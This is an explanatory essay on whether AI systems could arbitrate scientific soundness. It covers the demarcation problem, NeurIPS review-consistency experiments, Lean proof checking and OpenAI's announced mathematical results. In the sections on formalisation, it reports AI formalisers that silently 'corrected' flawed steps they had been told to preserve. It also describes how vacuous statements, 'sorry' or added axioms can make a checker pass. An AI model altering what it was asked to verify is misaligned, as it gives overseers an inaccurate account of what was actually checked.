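# Could AI systems become the arbiters of which scientific work is correct and which is crankish?

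## What would it mean for AI to decide which scientific work is sound?

Scientists, editors and amateurs now use AI systems for work that experts used to do, such as reviewing a paper, looking for the error in a proof, or judging whether a new theory of gravity holds up. Nearly all of these systems are built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that produce and analyse text. Their answers are usually advice that people can ignore. But if the answers proved right often enough, people might start to treat them as final, and a claim would count as sound or crankish because of the AI's verdict. Whether that could happen depends on how well the systems judge and on what people would be asking them to judge.

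The question has become practical because papers now take little effort to write, while checking them still takes an expert's time. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, papers that authors make public before peer review. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a new limit on how much one person may submit. In October, with the limit in force, the total rose again to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). AI accounts for part of the rise. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* cites an analysis in *Science* of more than two million preprints, which found that authors who seemed to use AI had raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on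 the field. Some of that is harmless, since many researchers use the tools to tidy up their English. But outsiders can now also produce papers on subjects that once took years of training even to write about.

The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, December 2026) describes how a journal returned one of Turner's papers unreviewed because it had more submissions than it could handle. In *Peer Review at Capacity*, Moreno (2026), a journal editor, reports having to send out more and more invitations to get one suitable report. Moreno thinks the problem is partly that a few dependable reviewers do much of the work, and that manuscripts moving from journal to journal are reviewed again each time. If that is right, better organisation would relieve some of the pressure, and the case for AI reviewers is a little weaker than the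 submission figures suggest.

### True, sound, new, important

People who ask whether a paper is "correct" may mean any of four things, two of which are whether its claims are true and whether the paper is sound. A claim is true if it matches the world or the mathematics. A paper is sound if its methods and reasoning support its conclusions. A sound paper can still reach a false conclusion, as when a careful drug trial shows an effect that does not exist because of how patients happened to be assigned to groups. A proof with a gap is unsound, but its theorem may still be true.

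A result's novelty depends on the existing literature, and its importance depends on what other people can do with it. A correct paper can fall short on either. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* reports a case from the mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss in which a critic dismissed a paper as makeshift work even though it correctly solved a long-open problem. In the same article, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complains more generally that papers of this sort explain little, while mathematicians want to understand a result as well as know that it holds.

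An AI judge could be good at one of the four and poor at the rest. Checking novelty is largely a matter of search. A reader can often assess soundness from the manuscript, the data and the code. But the manuscript usually can't settle whether an empirical claim is true, so a judge that only reads can only estimate that. An AI's verdict that a paper is "correct" therefore means little unless we know which of the four it assessed.

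### What makes someone a crank

The word "crank" describes how a person treats evidence and correction as well as what they claim. A crank holds to a supposed discovery that experts find baseless, even after they explain why. In the nineteenth century the logician Augustus De Morgan collected such cases, among them James Smith, who maintained that π is exactly 3⅛. Smith was a crank less because he was wrong than because he kept defending his value after being corrected. Working mathematicians also publish faulty proofs fairly often, but they withdraw or repair them when somebody finds the gap.

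Scientists who do first-rate work can still be cranky about one subject. Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, an opinion column by a science journalist, recalls that the great chemist Linus Pauling spent his last decades promoting huge doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer, despite strong contrary evidence. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who helped explain how stars make the elements, told the columnist that flu viruses come from outer space. On the other hand, a claim that contradicts what most experts in the field believe is not crankish if its author answers objections and would give it up under the right evidence, even if it turns out to be false.

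From a manuscript alone, an AI judge can therefore call the work baseless but not call the author a crank. For that, it would need to see how the author responded when someone pointed out the mistake, and that response is recorded in letters and referee reports, if at all.

### The search for a criterion

Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the demarcation problem, which is how to tell science from non-science, especially pseudoscience. Karl Popper's answer was falsifiability, meaning that to be scientific, a statement must be "capable of conflicting with possible, or conceivable observations". This test excludes any theory that fits every possible outcome, but not the claim that all planets move in ellipses, because someone could observe a planet that doesn't.

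Popper's test concerns the logical form of a statement, so a statement can pass it and still be plainly false. Larry Laudan objected in "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983) that the test admits as scientific "every crank claim which makes ascertainably false assertions". Popper regarded astrology as a clear case of pseudoscience, yet astrologers make predictions that researchers have tested and found wrong. Laudan reviewed the historical attempts at a criterion, concluded that all had failed, and argued that philosophers should stop looking for one. Many well-founded beliefs, such as those a good carpenter has about the trade, are not science, and many scientific conjectures lack good support. Laudan thought philosophers should instead distinguish reliable from unreliable knowledge, whether or not it is called science.

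Some philosophers kept trying to separate science from pseudoscience. Sebastian Lutz replied that one condition might serve to rule things out and a different one to rule things in, so demarcation does not need a single condition that all science meets and nothing else does. Massimo Pigliucci and others think of the sciences as a family whose members resemble one another but have no feature common to all. On this view, several weak signs together can justify a verdict that none would justify alone. Paul Thagard's proposal is somewhat similar. He counts a theory as pseudoscientific if it has long made less progress than its rivals and left many problems unsolved, and if its adherents make little effort to solve them, show no interest in how it compares with other theories, and pick the evidence that suits them.

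None of this gives a programmer a rule to write down. An LLM could apply falsifiability in seconds, but a crank who predicts the wrong mass for the electron would pass, because the prediction can be tested. Weighing weak signs is closer to what an LLM already does, but the weights must come from either instructions or patterns in the training text. The signs that are easiest to pick up (no university address, home-made vocabulary, a promise to overturn Einstein) reveal more about the author than about the argument. Thagard's signs are better, but they concern what a whole community did over decades, so no single manuscript contains them. Laudan's advice is probably the most useful. One can ask an LLM whether a particular proof or piece of evidence supports a particular claim, without asking whether the work is crankish, and other people can check the answer.

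### How science sorts claims without AI

Working scientists do not apply a demarcation criterion either. Claims pass through a series of filters, and the early ones are coarse. At arXiv, volunteer moderators look for low-quality submissions but do not referee the papers. Until January 2026, new authors could qualify to submit with an academic email address; since then they have needed an endorsement from an established author, according to Gault (2026). In May 2026, arXiv announced year-long bans for authors who submit AI output they have plainly not checked, but it has no such ban for promoting fringe or discredited theories, according to ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing*.

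Journal editors make the next cut by desk rejection, turning a paper away before any reviewer sees it. Much of this early sorting goes by who the author is. The Scientific American columnist admits as much about his own trade: he could not find the flaws in the theories that strangers sent him, any more than he could check the mathematics of quantum electrodynamics, so he relied on experts at places like Caltech and Cambridge and threw the rest away. Institutions have done the same under pressure. In the eighteenth century so many people sent the academies of Europe their squared circles and perpetual-motion machines that, one after another, the academies stopped examining them. That policy would have lost a correct solution along with the wrong ones, had anyone sent one in. (For squaring the circle, at least, nobody could have: mathematicians later proved it impossible.)

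Papers that survive go to peer review. Two or three researchers in the field, usually unpaid, read the paper and advise the editor, who decides whether to publish it. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that reviewers seldom have time to check the citations or inspect the code. After publication, other groups may try to replicate the result if they care enough to spend the money. Over the following years, researchers build on the claim or quietly stop citing it, and a consensus forms. Nobody issues a final verdict at any stage, so an AI arbiter would take on a role that nobody has now.

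### What happens when two committees read the same paper

Human review has done poorly when researchers have tested it. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment from about 1980 in which researchers resubmitted papers to the journals that had already published them. Only three of thirty-eight editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went on to review, and the journals rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

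The best measurements of how consistently peer reviewers judge papers come from NeurIPS, a leading conference in machine learning, where conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other fields. In 2014 its programme chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale at the 2021 conference, without telling the committees that another committee was reviewing the same papers.

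| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted by one committee, rejected by the other (share of accepted papers) | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected by one committee, accepted by the other (share of rejected papers) | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had rerun the process with a different committee. The committees disagreed roughly a third less often than they would have by chance. Many of the split decisions were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a split as agreement if a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way, the 2021 disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. The committees agreed little on which papers deserved special prominence. One chose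 29 and the other chose 25, with three in common.

Most of the committees' disagreement seems to have been over merit rather than soundness, so it does not show that half of the accepted papers were unsound. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all of the paper's reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's private opinion of the paper. Shared quality and private opinion explained about equal amounts of the variation that remained after they adjusted for harshness (1.28 and 1.27 in the model's units). They suggest that this is unsurprising, because reviewers score novelty as well as rigour, and tastes differ more on novelty. In 2021, the chairs accepted a paper that both committees had reviewed if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers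 for that reason. Both committees may still have missed flaws in the same papers, which an experiment on agreement cannot detect.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the accepted papers, review scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that were later published elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. The two chairs concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure influence, and influential papers can be wrong.

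According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the two experiments remain the only direct measurements of their kind. Huang used public scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to estimate how often a second committee would have decided differently. The estimate was 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. The work is exploratory and by one independent researcher, and when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it made reviewers look somewhat more consistent than they were.

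An AI judge should be measured against this record rather than against perfection. But its rate of agreement with human verdicts shows very little about whether it can judge. A machine that rejected all 882 papers in 2021 would have agreed with either committee about 77% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other.

Consistent decisions are also weak evidence of correct ones. *APRES* (2026) describes LLM review committees whose decisions vary much less from one run to the next than those of human committees. But Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees that picked papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly and be wrong. They add that when errors are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, so that no one type of paper loses every time. An author whom one human committee misjudges can try another journal, but if every journal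 used the same model, each would make the same mistake.

### Kinds of error, and what they cost

A more informative test compares verdicts with the facts. An AI judge can accept work that is wrong (a false acceptance) or reject work that is right (a false rejection). When the task is to find particular errors in a paper, recall is the share of the real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real. Improving one tends to worsen the other. A checker that reports only the one glaring mistake it is sure of will have high precision but may have very low recall.

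Precision is easier to measure than recall, because an expert can judge each criticism individually. Kim and colleagues report that 95.5% of the points raised by their own AI reviewing service were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence, against 59.8% and 57.6% for two rival services. That standard is stricter than precision alone, but it doesn't measure what the service missed. Measuring recall requires a full list of a paper's faults, which nobody has. Kim and colleagues used a human reviewer's criticisms as a stand-in. A single AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of them, and a second human reviewer recovered 25.8%.

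How much a verdict can be trusted also depends on the base rate, which is the share of the claims being judged that are correct. Suppose a hypothetical judge accepts 90% of correct claims and 5% of wrong ones. If it judges 1,000 papers and half are correct, it accepts 450 correct papers and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of its acceptances are right. If the same judge gets 1,000 outsiders' theories and only ten are correct, it accepts nine correct theories and about fifty wrong ones, so only about 15% of its acceptances are right.

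The harm from an AI system's error depends on how people use the system. Kim and colleagues built their service to give authors criticism before they submit. People still make the decisions, and a false alarm wastes an hour or so of an author's time. An AI system can also filter which papers people see. Buzzard says it has become impossible to go through each day's new mathematics papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable. Mistaken rejections by such a filter are hard to notice because nobody reads the rejected papers.

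An AI would be an arbiter of science if people treated its verdicts as settling whether work is sound. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, raised this prospect in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* when he asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should "be deciding what's good science". He and his co-author Steven Worthington suggest that some journals could drop routine human reviews and have an editor judge each paper using an AI review and the author's reply. The AI would formally be an adviser, but an editor with three hundred papers to judge in a week might follow its recommendation every time, making it the arbiter even though nobody had decided that it should be.

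## Can AI settle whether a mathematical proof is correct?

Experts in mathematics already treat the verdict of a proof checker as close to final. A proof checker is a program, separate from any LLM, that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. It works only on formal proofs, which are written in a language that makes every step explicit. Writing a formal proof of a new result used to take specialists months or years, so few people did it. LLMs can now do it in hours or days. LLMs also judge proofs written in ordinary prose, as a referee would, but those judgments deserve much less trust than a proof checker's verdict.

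### How a computer checks a proof

The most widely used language for formal proofs is Lean. To check a claim, someone writes it as a precise statement in Lean, writes the proof as code, and runs the program. Here is a complete example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
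  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c. The other three lines are the proof. The two "obtain" lines name the numbers a and b, which exist by assumption. The last line uses a + b as c and checks that m + n equals 2(a + b). Replacing m with 2a and n with 2b, then multiplying out 2(a + b), gives 2a + 2b on both sides.

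Commands such as "rw" are shorthand that Lean expands into a fully detailed proof. It then passes the proof to the kernel, a small program that applies the rules of Lean's logic and accepts or rejects each step. If the last line had used a + b + 1, the two sides would not have matched and Lean would have reported an error. The rest of Lean is large and probably has bugs, but they can't normally make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel rechecks everything. A bug in the kernel could make Lean accept one, so its developers keep it small, and other programmers have written independent versions that can recheck the same proofs.

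The kernel has no information about who wrote a proof, so it gives the same answer whether a professor, an LLM or a crank submits the code. It also remains reliable when many submissions are bad, because it accepts practically no invalid proofs. If an LLM fails a thousand times before it succeeds, the successful proof is no less certain.

We learn much less from a rejection, because the kernel rejects even a correct argument if it is missing one routine step or contains a typing mistake. So a failed check shows only that this code does not prove this statement. To show that the statement is false, someone has to prove its negation, and the kernel can check that proof too.

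### What the kernel leaves open

The kernel checks the formal statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement matches what the author claims to have proved. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with three reasonable-looking Lean versions of a standard theorem: every continuous function on a compact set (such as a closed interval) attains its maximum.

In the faithful version, a nonempty compact set contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y. The second version omits the condition that the set is nonempty. That makes it false, since an empty set contains no such point, so no proof of it would pass the kernel's check. The third version reverses the order: for every point y, there is some point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is true of any function, because x can be y. Lean would accept a one-line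 proof of it, even under the name "extreme value theorem". To notice the problem, a person has to read the statement and know what the theorem should be.

A definition can also be at fault. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author compared seven formalisations by an LLM with the statements in the original mathematical articles and found that three did not match. One had a gap in its central definition, one covered only one direction of an equivalence, and one defined a probability in a way that made the statement trivial. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, but *FormalEvolve* (2026) has a larger sample. In an audit of statements that an automated judge had already approved, 42 or 43 out of 50 were faithful to the intended meaning, depending on the method that produced them. About one in seven of the approved statements was therefore wrong, though today's models may well do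 better.

Added assumptions are easier to detect. Someone writing a proof in Lean can declare a new axiom, or write "sorry" to mark a step as unproved, and either could make almost any statement pass. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so a program can check for both. The tests in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), for example, reject any submission that contains a "sorry", a new axiom or certain other constructs that bypass the check. But Lean accepts an assumption written into the theorem itself, and only a reader can judge whether it assumes what needed to be proved.

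Some projects also give this reading to LLMs. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a model compare each formal statement with the step it came from, including the direction of every implication. TauCetiProject, which uses AI to review Lean code, instructs its reviewers to look for vacuous statements. *M2F* (2026) relies on a human expert instead, on the grounds that a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement. Human review seems safer for now, and it need not take long. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for each result. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the company blog noze, calculated that a reader had to check twelve formal statements by eye instead of 249 pages.

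Those few statements need careful reading, though, because an LLM can easily try again. If attempts to prove a true and difficult statement keep failing while a slightly wrong version is easy to prove, the attempt that finally passes is quite likely to be of the wrong version. Reading the statement also won't show whether it matters, and neither will the kernel's acceptance, since the kernel applies the same test to the proof about even numbers as to the solution of a famous problem.

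### One theorem, two proofs

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is, roughly, whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI says it need not, because its unreleased system constructed a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that, according to OpenAI, this confirms statements C and D of the institute's official formulation, with a smooth external force acting on the fluid. Anyone comparing the formal statement with the prize problem therefore has to check what the formal statement assumes about the force.

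OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof. The agents took about 88 hours to find the argument, and GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, took another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Two weeks later, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had trouble learning anything from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper "is not written for humans". The Clay Institute said only that the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* (2026).

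In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof is not a translation of the paper. They introduce the problem with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A flawed proof of this factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative when x is below 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into a Lean proof, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem. The kernel accepted that proof, even though the user's original argument was wrong.

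Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences in the Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The nearest result in the Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series, so Lean's kernel has never checked the paper's stronger bound. For a later estimate of the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument, and the two are hard to compare. When the researchers directed GPT-6 Astra to the first lemma, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes. Using AI to check papers against code could therefore become routine, although in this case the researchers had told the model where to look.

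None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim it is. The functions in the lemma are infinitely differentiable, so an extra derivative may be harmless. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians thus have strong grounds to believe the theorem but weaker grounds to rely on any particular lemma in the paper, which matters because people who want to build on the work will take their lemmas from the paper.

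Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in general, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a classic problem that no program can solve. The result is less restrictive than it sounds because it concerns a method that would have to work for every possible text, including ambiguous ones. It does not prevent a mathematician or a model from comparing one lemma with one piece of code, and an author can always remove an ambiguity when asked.

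The same pattern appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-spheres, spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove a well-known conjecture, and a Lean proof establishes that one exists. But the lead paper and the Lean proof use different mathematical tools to tell the spaces apart, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). The papers also claim that infinitely many exotic four-spheres exist, which the Lean proof does not cover. As of early December, specialists had only begun to examine the papers.

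The gap between a formal statement and its public announcement can be even wider. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Another Millennium problem asks for a proof of this and of a further property called the mass gap. A committee of five physicists examined the 1,147-page manuscript for about a month before releasing it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, then complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that their assessment mostly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the prose. He denies that the result solves half of the prize problem. He also objects that OpenAI described one part as "a unified completion of the Standard Model" although the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. Woit is a single critic and had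 looked only quickly at that last part. If he is right, though, the public claim would be false even if all the Lean code were valid.

### 722 manuscripts at once

The kernel can check only results that somebody has formalised. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems.

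OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but more may need correction, since nobody could have read the whole collection in a day.

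One of the manuscripts shows the kernel at its most useful. Suppose you want to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven colours are enough, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not. Самойлова (2026), in *Внутренняя модель OpenAI получила 372 новых решения математических задач*, reports that the release includes a proof that the answer is not five either, which leaves six or seven. OpenAI reportedly has this result in Lean. A suitable formal statement is short enough for an undergraduate to check:

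```lean
¬ ∃ c : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2) → Fin 5,
    ∀ x y, dist x y = 1 → c x ≠ c y
```

The theorem states that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ. Once a reader is satisfied with those two lines, the length and ugliness of the proof don't affect whether the theorem is true.

Describing the plane in Lean as ℝ × ℝ, pairs of real numbers, changes the problem, even though it looks equivalent. Lean's main library measures the distance between two such pairs as the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences, not as the ordinary straight-line distance. With that distance, four colours are enough, because one can cut the plane into unit squares and colour each by whether its row and its column are odd or even. An amateur could therefore get Lean to accept a proof that four colours suffice for "the plane", which would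 appear to refute de Grey but would only be an easy result about a different kind of distance.

There is no such short cut for other results in the release, such as the proof of the Hodge conjecture for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties. Even stating this result in Lean requires definitions of complex varieties, their cohomology and the special classes that the conjecture concerns, and a specialist would have to check each definition. If a result has not been formalised, a specialist has to read the whole proof.

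The specialists have made a slow start. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and found seven that seemed relevant to him, but only one had a Lean verification. In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell University says that OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean check. Infobae also reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A stranger with a correct proof might have written something that looked much the same. A Lean proof of a short statement would give Bauerschmidt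 a reason to keep the email, and that may be formalisation's greatest value to people without a reputation, including amateurs who write their proofs with a chatbot.

A Lean proof cannot settle some questions about this work, including whether it used other people's ideas. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been close to their own Navier–Stokes solution, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. The kernel's check of the proof would give the same result whether or not the allegation is true.

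### Proofs in ordinary prose

Nearly all mathematical proofs are still written in prose, and prose proofs leave out steps. An author writes "it is easy to see" or "by a standard argument", and the reader has to judge whether the missing step really is routine. A fluent argument that assumes the difficult step looks very much like one that skips an easy step, and LLMs have tended to accept too many of these gaps as routine.

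*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov et al., 2025) compared human and LLM grading of several models' solutions to the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad. Experienced human judges gave most models under 5%. LLMs grading the same solutions gave marks up to twenty times higher, because they gave credit for unjustified reasoning. Stronger models soon graded much better. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of some 5,000 proofs that people had graded as right or wrong, the best model agreed with the human verdict about 85% of the time, compared with about 90% for a second human judge. Models that write far better proofs have since replaced all of those tested, so these figures probably understate how well current models grade. But the figures come from competition problems, which have short solutions and known answers. In research, the grader has no answer key, and a gap in the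 proof may lie in a technique that only a few people use.

First Proof, a challenge that ran in February 2026, came closer to those conditions. Its organisers posed ten problems from their own research, and OpenAI published its model's attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Even with a frontier model and capable mathematicians at hand, it first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, then changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented.

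An obvious remedy is to combine the two methods by having an LLM translate each step of a prose proof into Lean and using the kernel to find the incorrect ones. *LeanSide* (2026) tried this on students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so the translation failed about ten times as often on the steps a checker needs to catch. In twelve cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes, that kept the Lean code from compiling. The system revised the code until it compiled, and in doing so corrected the mistake, although it had been instructed to preserve the meaning even when it was wrong. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. It is the same fault as in the polynomial example, and it produces false acceptances because the system checks a corrected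 step instead of the one the student wrote.

LLMs can already give useful advice on proofs written in prose. Before the deadline for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, Google offered authors a private check of their papers by a version of its Gemini model, with comments within a day. Google's own report, *Gemini provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists at STOC 2026* (2025), says that authors opted in for more than 80% of the submitted papers. Of those who answered its survey, 97% found the comments helpful and 81% said that their paper had become clearer. In one case, the check found an error that had gone unnoticed for months and made the proof entirely wrong.

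These figures come from a survey of authors, so they measure satisfaction. They don't measure what share of errors the tool catches, because authors cannot report an error that both they and the tool missed. The survey is therefore evidence about the tool's value as an adviser, but it provides almost no evidence about how often a paper that the tool passes is correct. A programme committee would need to know that rate before it could let the tool make any decisions.

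People still read a prose proof when it matters enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026). One of them, Thomas Bloom, wrote that the original proof was completely valid but that people had improved it significantly. Peer review worked well here, but this was a single famous result that several first-rate mathematicians were eager to check, and 722 manuscripts cannot all get that attention.

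### What a verdict would have ended

The Kepler conjecture is that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof consisting of about 300 pages of argument and a very large computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years their leader reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of it and had run out of energy. The journal still published the paper in 2005.

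Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty. In 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof in two systems that work on the same principle as Lean. It took him and more than twenty collaborators until 2014. They corrected errors in the original text, none of them fatal, and formalised a reorganised version of the argument rather than the one the referees had read. The formal proof therefore showed that the conjecture is true, but did not verify the proof as printed in the *Annals*. Hardly anyone minded, because the doubt had been about the theorem, and its statement is short enough for anybody to compare with the formal version. The twelve referees had struggled with the sheer amount of checking, which a kernel does more reliably than people.

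The dispute over the abc conjecture is different. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. According to the conjecture, for any exponent larger than 1, c exceeds r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, that claimed to prove the conjecture using a theory he had developed himself. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with him in Kyoto and concluded that the proof of one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, has a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory, mainly because they treated certain objects as identical that he keeps distinct. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most number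 theorists outside his circle still do not accept the proof.

An LLM's opinion would have changed little here, because whichever side it rejected could say that the model had misread the theory or repeated claims from its training text. The abc conjecture takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so a complete Lean proof would immediately end the argument over whether it is true. The proof would settle whether Mochizuki's papers contained a proof only if the code followed his argument, and the Navier–Stokes case shows how easily an AI formaliser can take another route without being asked to.

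A failed attempt would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the formaliser had misunderstood the theory, as he said of Scholze and Stix. Even if someone proved in Lean that the disputed corollary, as formalised, was false, he could answer that this was not his corollary. Still, Mochizuki has spoken in favour of formalising the theory in Lean, and even an unfinished attempt might help. In Lean, an author cannot treat two objects as the same in one line and as different in the next without an explicit rule for passing between them. Both sides would have to write down that rule, which they have been arguing about since 2018.

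## Can AI tell whether an empirical finding is true?

Lean's kernel can check a proof because the proof contains everything its conclusion depends on. A paper about a new drug is only someone's account of a trial. Whether the drug works depends on what happened to the patients in that trial and what would happen to other patients, so a program cannot verify the claim from the paper alone, however well it reads.

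Even if every study were done correctly, some published findings would be false. Suppose researchers run trials of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. The trials detect 80% of the drugs that work, but chance differences between patients also produce an apparent effect for 5% of the drugs that don't. The researchers will report 80 real effects and 45 spurious ones. More than a third of their positive findings will be false, and a judge who read all 125 papers would find little in them to distinguish the false findings from the true ones.

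An AI system can gather evidence about a finding by looking for errors in the paper, rerunning the analysis, comparing the claim with other literature, or predicting the result of repeating the experiment. Looking for errors and rerunning the analysis test whether the paper is sound. Comparison and prediction bear more directly on whether the claim is true, but they give only a probability.

### Ninety-six per cent against twenty-seven

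In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues published the experiment usually cited on how well human reviewers spot errors. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised clinical trials, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment. They sent the reports to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each report, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the experiment as evidence that reviewers are usually poor at detecting major flaws in trials.

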